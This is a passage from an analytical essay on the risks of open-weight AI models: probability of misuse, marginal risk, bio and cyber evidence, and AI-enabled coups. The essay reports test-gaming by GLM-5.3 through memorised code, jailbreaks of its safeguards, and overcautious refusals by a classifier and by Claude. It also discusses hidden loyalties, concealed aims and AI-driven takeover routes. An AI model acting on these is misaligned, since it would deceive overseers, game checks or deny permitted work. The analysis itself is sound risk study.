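Sotos nevertheless argues that these survival times are the best case for a given average P, because any variation around the average would shorten them. This is true of differences between holders. If one person in a million is certain to attack and the others never would, the average is one in a million but disaster is certain. The argument fails, however, for uncertainty that affects all holders alike. Uncertainty about whether an attack is feasible at all, for example, makes survival more likely for the same average, as the earlier table shows.

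### Estimating p when nothing has happened

No one is publicly known to have caused mass deaths with an open-weight model. That record is consistent with a wide range of values for p, so it doesn't show that p is negligible.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. They use the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, then with 95 per cent confidence its probability is below 3/n. The rule follows from the formula for at least one misuse. The chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n when p is small.

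Suppose that 100,000 people have each run a capable model for a year and none has caused mass harm. The rule puts p below three in 100,000 per year. If the number of holders then grew to a million and p were at that limit, mass harm within a year would be practically certain. But p could also be zero, so the clean record is consistent with both no danger and near-certain mass harm.

To bring the limit on p down to one in a million, three million people would have to hold the model for a year without an attack. But if p really were one in a million, letting that many people hold it for a year would carry a 95 per cent chance of at least one attack.

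The limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that the rule can suggest a higher frequency for an unobserved side effect than the true one. Laplace's rule of succession estimates p as 1/(n + 2), assuming at the start that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Applied to the same 100,000 holders, it implies a 91 per cent chance that the next million would include at least one attacker. That figure comes mostly from the starting assumption, which makes p as likely to be above one half as below it.

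*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Neither question has a good answer for open weights. Police may stop a plot without disclosing it, and an amateur whose cultures die leaves no public trace, so researchers don't learn about the near misses that would tell them most about p. Nobody knows how many people hold the largest models either. Models also change, so a year in which nobody caused a pandemic with the models of 2025 reveals little about the models of 2027, since p may have been zero for the earlier models only because they were too weak.

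The alternative is to estimate the parts of p separately, as Righetti did. Researchers can measure how much a model helps an amateur in a laboratory without waiting for an attack, but they can't run an experiment to find out how many people would want to carry one out.

### Marginal risk

Even a reliable value of P is not enough to decide whether to publish a model, because part of the risk would exist without the release. Suppose that ten capable misusers already have all the help they need, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing mass harm in a given year. The yearly risk is 1.0 per cent. If a release raises their number to 100, the yearly risk becomes 9.5 per cent, so the release adds 8.5 percentage points. If the model only duplicates help the ten could already get and enables no new misusers, it adds no risk, however many people download it.

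Assessing only the marginal risk of each release can miss a large cumulative increase. In the same example, nine successive models might each add ten capable misusers. Each release would raise the yearly risk by less than one percentage point, but together they would raise it from 1.0 to 9.5 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a tolerable level of total risk first.

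Because the yearly risk of at least one misuse levels off as the number of capable misusers grows, a regulator who looked only at each increase would become more lenient as the total risk rose. Where 1,000 capable misusers already exist, the yearly risk is 63 per cent, and ten more add only 0.4 of a percentage point.

The best-known method for assessing marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They divide the work into six steps:

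1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of the risk exists without open models.
3. Establish which defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to what is new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The second and third steps give the risk before release, and the fourth and fifth show how much release would change it. The baseline can be a world without the model or one where the same model is offered only as a closed service. Using the closed service as the baseline requires checking how well its safeguards work in practice.

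Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found six incomplete. One of the six, a study of pandemic pathogens, showed that an open model could provide accurate information about them but did not compare this with what people could find on the internet. An incomplete study can still be right about the danger, as they point out, but it is not enough to show that open models increase it.

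They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems. The risk from fake sexual images of real people seemed considerable to them, since anyone could adapt an open model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop. When they assessed the first case in early 2024, they assumed that defenders would keep their advantage as models improved. The hacking abilities AISI measured in the open-weight models of 2026 are a good reason to repeat that analysis.

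The framework is not enough to decide whether to publish a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. Few developers use it consistently. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools.

Many evaluations also leave the attacker undefined. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, examined the safety policies of twelve AI developers. One company, Magic, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others refer only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and some describe no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after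 release. If one laboratory assumes the attacker is an undergraduate and another assumes a state programme, nobody can meaningfully compare their estimates of marginal risk.

Zhang proposes that evaluators describe the attacker before they run a test, using six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Time, for example, runs from less than a day to more than six months, and money from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Rating each attribute separately lets evaluators describe unusual attackers, such as a small extremist cell with little money but plenty of knowledge and patience.

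These choices can change a result a lot. If a model succeeds at a task in 1 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one success, and one who makes a hundred has about a 63 per cent chance. An evaluator who allows only five attempts would greatly underestimate what a patient attacker could do. Zhang does not estimate how many people fit each profile, so a developer would still need figures like Righetti's to turn a test result into a probability of mass harm.

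## What one malicious holder can actually do

A capable misuser's chance of success depends heavily on the kind of attack. Breaking into computer systems takes little more than a computer, and a model can do much of the work itself. A model can only give advice to someone trying to start an epidemic, who still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Evidence about one kind of attack is therefore a poor guide to the other.

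### Biological attacks before AI

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had far more resources than a lone attacker would. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, a great deal of money, its own laboratories and a biological programme led by a man with graduate training in virology. It tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows these attacks killed nobody, partly because its anthrax came from a harmless strain. Its chemical attacks were deadlier. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

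Aum's failure shows that money and scientists were not enough in 1993. It is weaker evidence about an attacker with a good AI model, because a knowledgeable adviser might have noticed some of the sect's mistakes. But people who make such mistakes may also misunderstand or ignore good advice.

Other attackers used agents that were easier to handle. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, making 751 people ill but killing no one. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself before he could stand trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one person could carry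 out the attack, but he had worked with anthrax for decades.

No terrorist is publicly known to have started an epidemic, but only a few serious attempts are on record, and nearly all involved agents that hardly spread from person to person. These attempts are decent evidence that amateurs fail, but very weak evidence about what an expert could do with a contagious virus.

### Novices in a laboratory

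*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants worked with a harmless one. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other half had only the internet. Nobody coached either group in the laboratory work.

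Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, but even this could have been chance. The people with AI also got further through the tasks they did not finish, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have slightly reduced the chance of success or considerably increased it.

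The trial was too small to settle the main question. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time. It would have detected a tripling of the odds about 73 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, while a panel of experts and experienced forecasters expected 12 and 27 per cent. Both predictions were far too high, which is a reason to be wary of other expert guesses about what AI can do for amateurs.

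Several findings may explain why the models helped so little. They often recommended the wrong materials on one of the hardest tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to do something by hand. Two in five participants with AI never gave a model a photograph of their work. People who used AI heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used it lightly, so more access alone would probably not have changed much, though more skilful use might have.

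In some ways the trial was easier than a real attack. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so nobody had to buy supplies or set up a laboratory. Some tasks were simpler than the real work, and nobody had to combine them into a single project. In other ways the trial was harder. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, while some of the attackers in the estimate by Righetti, who also co-authored the trial, would keep trying for a year.

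The trial also tested only beginners. Hong and colleagues point out that a trained scientist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so a model might help an expert more than it helps a beginner. They warn against treating their results as a worst case.

The models have also improved. Participants did not get GPT-5 until August, more than halfway through the trial. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. Anyone with the hardware can therefore now run a model that is probably stronger than any the participants used. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the 2026 models.

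### What open models know, and what developers can leave out

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes the tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. OpenAI retrained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, but it still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger.

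The biology results are less comforting when the models are compared with human experts. According to Zhang, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Zhang writes that Wallace and colleagues concluded that release could add new abilities in biology. Their own conclusion was milder, that gpt-oss might add marginally to what open-weight models could already do.

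Models scored close to experts on written tests in the same summer that novices with such models did no better in the laboratory than novices without them. Written tests therefore overstate what a beginner can do with a model. They may be a better guide to how much a model helps someone who already has the manual skills, but neither study measured that.

As models improve, tests also become less able to show that a model is safe. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A state programme is very different from one person, but a company that cannot rule out its model helping such a programme has little basis for ruling out that it would help a skilled individual.

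Developers can reduce the danger by leaving sensitive biology out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch on data with and without such text. The filtered models kept their other abilities and resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models had 6.9 billion parameters, about a four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science, and a well-funded team could retrain a model for longer than the researchers did. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, a recent preprint found that no current method withstands every attempt to tamper with a model.

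Filtering therefore helps more against amateurs than against experts, who could supply much of the missing knowledge themselves. It also works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers about dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but a model that can write and repair complicated software already has most of the skills needed to attack it.

### GLM-5.3 and hacking

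The clearest evidence about hacking with an open-weight model concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working attacks on software without human help. Anthropic had withheld its own Mythos Preview from the public that spring because that model could do the same.

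Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in a test on known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In another experiment, a smaller version of the model turned two publicly known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's attention and about $20 of computing. The researchers supervising such experiments knew what to ask for and could tell whether the result worked, so the experiments do not show that a beginner could do the same.

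Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, but the same techniques did not work on Claude models. This result matters most for use of GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service, because a skilled holder of the weights could probably remove better safeguards too.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for stricter testing of models like GLM-5.3, so independent checks are valuable. Two of them largely support its assessment. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security company Irregular gave the model 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. It refused none of them and completed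 three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar test.

Irregular also found a reason to discount some scores. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers planted flaws in publicly available programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful attempts they examined, the model had drawn on a memorised copy of the code. Comparing a program with the original makes a planted flaw easy to spot, but it would not help find a real undiscovered flaw, because the original would contain it too. Closed models also do this, so such tests may exaggerate the abilities of both open and closed models.

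The model's development also shows how much the danger of published weights can grow after release. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training. The company says cyber ability grew faster than it expected, and the model's scores on tests of building attacks more than doubled. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding flaws. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another team with enough skill and computing power could perhaps have used them to achieve something similar without telling anyone.

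### Open models in the hands of defenders

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of depending on a few companies. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3.

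In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Media Monitor*, Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because its questions about the break-in set off the security filters of closed models. A filter that checks only the question can't easily distinguish a victim from an attacker.

This is a real but limited advantage of open weights. The open model helped explain the attack afterwards, but there is no evidence that it stopped anything. Closed developers could also solve much of the problem by giving verified defenders access to models with fewer filters. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and the selected defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But somebody has to choose those defenders, and a small team may be left out or get access only after the emergency is over. The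 attack also came from a closed developer's own agents, so keeping weights private would not have prevented it.

Zhang doubts that wider access helps defenders as much as attackers. AI tools still make mistakes, and the operator of a water system has much more to lose from a faulty repair than an attacker has from a failed break-in. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts increasingly expected AI to favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term.

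### Tabarrok's case that the balance rarely changes

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that earlier technologies that also seemed likely to favour attackers changed the balance between attack and defence surprisingly little. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, so a criminal's phone now has more computing power than the largest companies once owned, yet viruses and ransomware are a nuisance and have not taken over the internet. The share of the world's population killed in war shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although weapons changed from swords to aircraft. Tabarrok suggests this is because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and a hacker has to protect his own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also makes them easier to attack.

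His evidence should lower confidence that AI must favour attackers. According to War on the Rocks, a publication on military affairs, attempts to predict shifts in the balance between attackers and defenders have often failed. But that is also a reason to doubt confident predictions that the balance will stay the same.

War deaths are a poor measure of what one person can do. Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok, pointed out that they depend on much besides technology, since governments change their plans when weapons change. He added that cheap weapons can let small groups do damage that is very expensive to prevent, as home-made bombs have done. Another commenter, Marcel D, thought it obvious that a lone attacker can kill far more people than in the past. A murderer with a sword might have killed a few people before others stopped him. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner deliberately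 crashed it, killing the 149 other people on board. Lone attackers could have become deadlier in this way even if the balance between armies had stayed the same.

Tabarrok's explanation also fails for a person who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon, the case that matters most to the asymmetry argument. Wei Dai pointed out in reply that such a person is not also a defender. David Manheim therefore thought the explanation was a reason to worry more about biology. If the balance has been stable because attackers had something to protect, its past stability is no reassurance about attackers with nothing to protect.

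The writer Gwern objected that the graph cannot show what the most destructive weapons would do if someone used them. Fewer than ten governments have ever been able to choose whether to build the worst nuclear weapons, and most national leaders want their countries to survive. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence that a large and varied group of people would also hold back.

### How defence improves with the same tools

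Even if attackers and defenders get the same AI model, the result depends on how much each side could already do. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, more investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

A small example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability q, independently of each other. Defenders fix everything they find in time. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which on average number

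100 × q × (1 − q).

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. If each side finds 1 per cent of the flaws, attackers have about one left to use. If each side finds half, they have 25, and if each finds 99 per cent, they have about one again. A model that is good but not excellent at finding flaws could therefore make software less safe even if everybody has it, while a much better one could make it safer.

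But an attacker may need only one flaw. When each side finds 99 per cent of the flaws, there is still a 63 per cent chance that the attacker finds at least one the defender missed. The chance drops to about 10 per cent only when each side finds 99.9 per cent. Real defenders have some advantages that the example leaves out, such as checking a program before they publish it, but they also keep adding new code with new flaws.

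No similar calculation works for pathogens, because finding a weakness in the human body does not repair it.

### How quickly defenders can recover

A software company can often write a fix within days and send it to every customer at almost no cost, but customers still have to install it. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later WannaCry, a self-spreading program, used that flaw to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in English hospitals that had not installed the fix. AI could make such delays more dangerous, since an attacker can study a published fix to find the flaw. If the attack then takes eight hours to build, as in Anthropic's experiment, an organisation that waits a month for regular maintenance is exposed for most of that month.

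Vaccines are much slower. Scientists designed one of the first Covid-19 vaccines within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. Testing and production took until December, and about half of the world's people were still not fully vaccinated at the end of 2021. Faster design with AI would have saved only a few days. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay made the general point that if some steps in defence always take people the same time, anything that speeds up both sides helps the attacker.

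Another commenter, Chris Said, added that people might face hundreds of engineered viruses instead of one. Even if scientists could make hundreds of vaccines, few people would want to take them all, and the immune system limits how much a single broad vaccine can do. The filtered air and masks in Buterin's imagined pandemic would work against many viruses at once, but somebody has to install the filters and distribute the masks before the attack.

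### Where one holder is enough

Most hacking follows the sum rule rather than the weakest-link rule. One criminal with GLM-5.3 can rob a company or shut down its computers, but the damage to society grows with the number of criminals. Publishing the weights could therefore still do a great deal of harm, and reducing the number of attackers would reduce that harm.

Programs that spread by themselves come closer to letting one person cause a catastrophe. In 2000 a student in the Philippines released the ILOVEYOU virus, which reached millions of computers within days and caused damage usually estimated in billions of dollars. One person could do this no matter how everyone else behaved. But it wasn't a catastrophe, because people removed the virus and went back to work.

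Attacks on power and water supplies could kill people. In the best-known successful attack, in 2015, a team widely linked to the Russian state cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine for no more than a few hours. A capable model might let a much smaller team do this, or keep the power off for longer. The networks that AISI simulated were undefended, so success on them does not show that one person could succeed against a real utility.

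Hendrycks and colleagues' other example, an AI agent that one person sends out to survive and spread, would also be a weakest-link harm if nobody could shut it down. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than offering the same model as a closed service. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, has an interest in that conclusion. The evidence may also be missing only because nobody has tried it with a sufficiently capable model.

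Biological agents that do not spread between people follow the sum rule, like bombs. One attacker might kill dozens or hundreds, and a second would add to the total. A contagious engineered virus is the one case in which a single success could plausibly kill millions, for the reasons that worry Amodei and Bostrom. It is much less certain that a single holder of an open-weight model could succeed. The trial by Hong and colleagues is some evidence that a beginner with a 2025 model would fail, but almost none that a trained virologist with a 2026 model would. There are many more trained virologists than Aum Shinrikyo had people in its laboratories.

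## Central control as a single point of failure

Howard, Buterin and the industry letter's signatories argue that central control can also fail because of one person. How serious this weakness is depends on how many helpers a would-be tyrant needs and how many other people could intervene.

### Why rulers have needed soldiers and officials

A ruler needs other people to arrest opponents, guard ministries and collect taxes, and those people can refuse. When senior Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, an elite special-forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

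A plot that needs many helpers is also hard to keep secret. If a coup needs 500 people and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of warning the authorities, the chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If ten people and a large number of obedient machines are enough, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Real soldiers are less independent than this, because they watch what their comrades do and coup leaders try to persuade all of them that success is certain, but a plot that needs hundreds of people is still more likely to be exposed than one that needs ten.

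In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for human helpers in a coup if it surpassed the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and could control robots well enough to replace soldiers. No such system exists yet, but they wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders considered it plausible within five or ten years.

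A coup would not require enough machines to replace a whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Military coups have been rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots would not necessarily provide that safeguard. AI workers could also make strikes less effective, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as is already the case in some oil-rich states.

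### Three routes to a coup

The most direct route to tyranny is a workforce of AI systems that put one leader's orders first. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robots during an international crisis. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Writing a better rule is hard because a head of state has real authority over the army, and many people would not want a robot to decide which side is right in a constitutional crisis.

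AI systems could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. A chief executive might tell the company's AI researchers to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and an army would eventually buy one. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until they can act on them, though such deception is still basic and easy to discover. Inserting a hidden loyalty into a major model today would also take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice, but there might be no colleagues involved if AI did the work.

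The remaining route is exclusive access to powerful abilities, which would matter even if no army or ministry relied on AI. The owner of a far better hacking system could take over other people's weapons, and a politician with a far better AI strategist could win elections and then dismantle the checks on his power. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and a company whose AI improves itself might leave the others behind. As AI replaced researchers, fewer people inside each company would have full access.

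Safety measures can concentrate control further. Developers will probably withhold their most dangerous systems from the public and most employees, while a chief executive or a president insists on an exception. Each restriction that keeps an ability from terrorists also increases the advantage of anyone exempt from it.

The evidence for these routes is reasoning and imagined scenarios, and Forethought does not estimate how likely a coup is. Some routes also need more than software. A company that secretly built an army of drones would have to hide factories, materials and electricity use, and hacking into an army's robots would achieve little unless the army already had many of them. The most plausible case is a head of state who gradually removes checks on his power. He already commands the army and appoints senior officials, so he would need AI to overcome fewer obstacles than a chief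 executive would.

### A model with five controllers

Dividing control among several people seems an obvious precaution, but it can increase the risk. Suppose that each controller of a powerful AI system has a 5 per cent chance of attempting a takeover over some period, and that an attempt succeeds unless something in the arrangement prevents it. With a sole controller, the risk is 5 per cent. With five controllers who decide independently, any of whom can succeed alone, it is

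1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 per cent.

This is the same formula that gives the chance of at least one misuse among the holders of an open-weight model. But if at least three of the five must join for a takeover to work, the risk is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12 per cent.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five controllers attempt it, and ten is the number of ways to choose three people from five.

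Five rival companies do not fit this last case, because each has its own complete model and can use it without the others' permission. They make a takeover less likely only if they can block one another, as Zuckerberg hopes they will. If each of the other four has an even chance of stopping one company's attempt, about one attempt in 16 succeeds and the overall risk is 1.6 per cent.

| Arrangement | Chance of a takeover |
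|---|---|
| One controller | 5% |
| Five controllers, any of whom can succeed alone | 23% |
| Five controllers, each with an even chance of stopping any other | 1.6% |
| Five controllers, at least three of whom must join | 0.12% |
| As above, but a government with a 5% chance of attempting a takeover can direct all five | 5.1% |

Five rival controllers are safer than one as long as each has about a one-in-three chance of stopping any of the others. Even that modest chance may be too much to expect if one company's AI has improved itself far beyond everyone else's, or if an attack is over before the rivals notice it.

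The last row of the table covers controllers that are not independent. If one government can direct all five, requiring three to agree gives almost no protection against that government. Even a 1 per cent chance that it attempts a takeover raises the total risk to 1.1 per cent, nearly ten times the risk with independent controllers.

All these percentages are illustrative, and the comparison between one controller and five also assumes that each person is equally likely to attempt a takeover. A sole controller might be more tempted, with no rival to fear and no independent expert to discover a hidden loyalty. Forethought calls a single national AI project a single point of failure partly for this reason and partly because one flaw or hidden loyalty could affect every system that the government and the army use. Forethought accepts that such a project could also reduce other dangers, for instance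 by ending the race between developers and protecting the weights from foreign spies.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government showed how much power it has over closed models. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, only for selected security partners. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it.

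The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the test and found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover.

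On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter from the commerce secretary quoted by Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique but also refused more harmless requests, and had promised to expand the government's early access to its most advanced models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described American regulation as "ad hoc".

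OpenAI came under similar pressure before the dispute with Anthropic was over. The White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first such request before a release. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed and that customers needed government clearance before getting access. The administration had lifted the restriction by 8 July, after CAISI tested the model, according to Axios.

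The same government restricted two competing companies within a month and briefly decided who could use some of the most capable models in the world. The companies did not control access independently, so a customer who kept both as suppliers in case one failed would have had trouble getting the newest model from either.

This was still far from a coup. The government restricted who could use the models but did not take them over, and there is no public evidence that officials gained any political advantage. Their stated concern was security, and they lifted the restrictions within weeks. Opponents of release can also point out that if the Amazon researchers had found a way to design a pandemic virus, switching Fable 5 off within hours could have saved many lives. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in law.

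### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The other conflict was about how the government may use a model. The Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to let the armed forces use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Forethought fears that uses like these could help someone stage a coup. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not try to control how the military operates, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the end of that week to agree.

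Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, according to Built In. On 4 March the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it was a supply-chain risk to national security. Rosen (2026), who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, called this unprecedented for an American company.

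Two courts reached different conclusions because they applied different laws, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, and blocked the designation under a statute concerned with sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a statute that covers "any person". The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its own contracts but does not bar the company from the rest of the federal government.

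The case was still open in November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

The judges in the majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, but thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that a model would refuse to work during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude declining to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic saying that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The concern is reasonable, because an army that depends on one company's model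 gives that company's executives some power over it. Forethought is at least as worried about executives as it is about presidents.

The dispute shows that a company can refuse a government's demand and survive, and that a court can undo part of the punishment. It does not show that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance, since the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, or that the Pentagon could force Anthropic to change its model. The Pentagon may not have needed to, because it had asked three other companies for the same thing. If a government needs only one supplier, companies can block it only if they all refuse. If each of four companies had an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing, all four would refuse about 6 per cent of the time. Competition between AI companies can therefore help a government that wants fewer limits, even though it makes it harder for one company to dominate.

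### How far open weights would help

Open weights would have solved the immediate problem Anthropic's customers had in June, but the best model they could have downloaded would have been several months behind Fable 5.

Open weights help less against a coup. The measured lag of about half a year between open and closed models covers only models the public can use, but companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. A chief executive would therefore be further ahead of an ordinary user of open weights than the published figures suggest. Forethought adds that once AI speeds up its own development, a delay of months could mean an enormous difference in ability.

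Computing power would also remain unequal. Forethought warns that if a few people own most of the computers that run a model, they can keep exclusive access to the best abilities even when everyone has the same model. Kimi K3 needs at least eight advanced chips to run. A company with 100,000 such chips could run 12,500 copies of a model that size, while a group of citizens with one eight-chip server could run one. Stopping a coup may take much less computing power than carrying it out. An opposition party might need only a few copies to discover that an order is illegal or a video is fake, though it could not stop armed robots that way.

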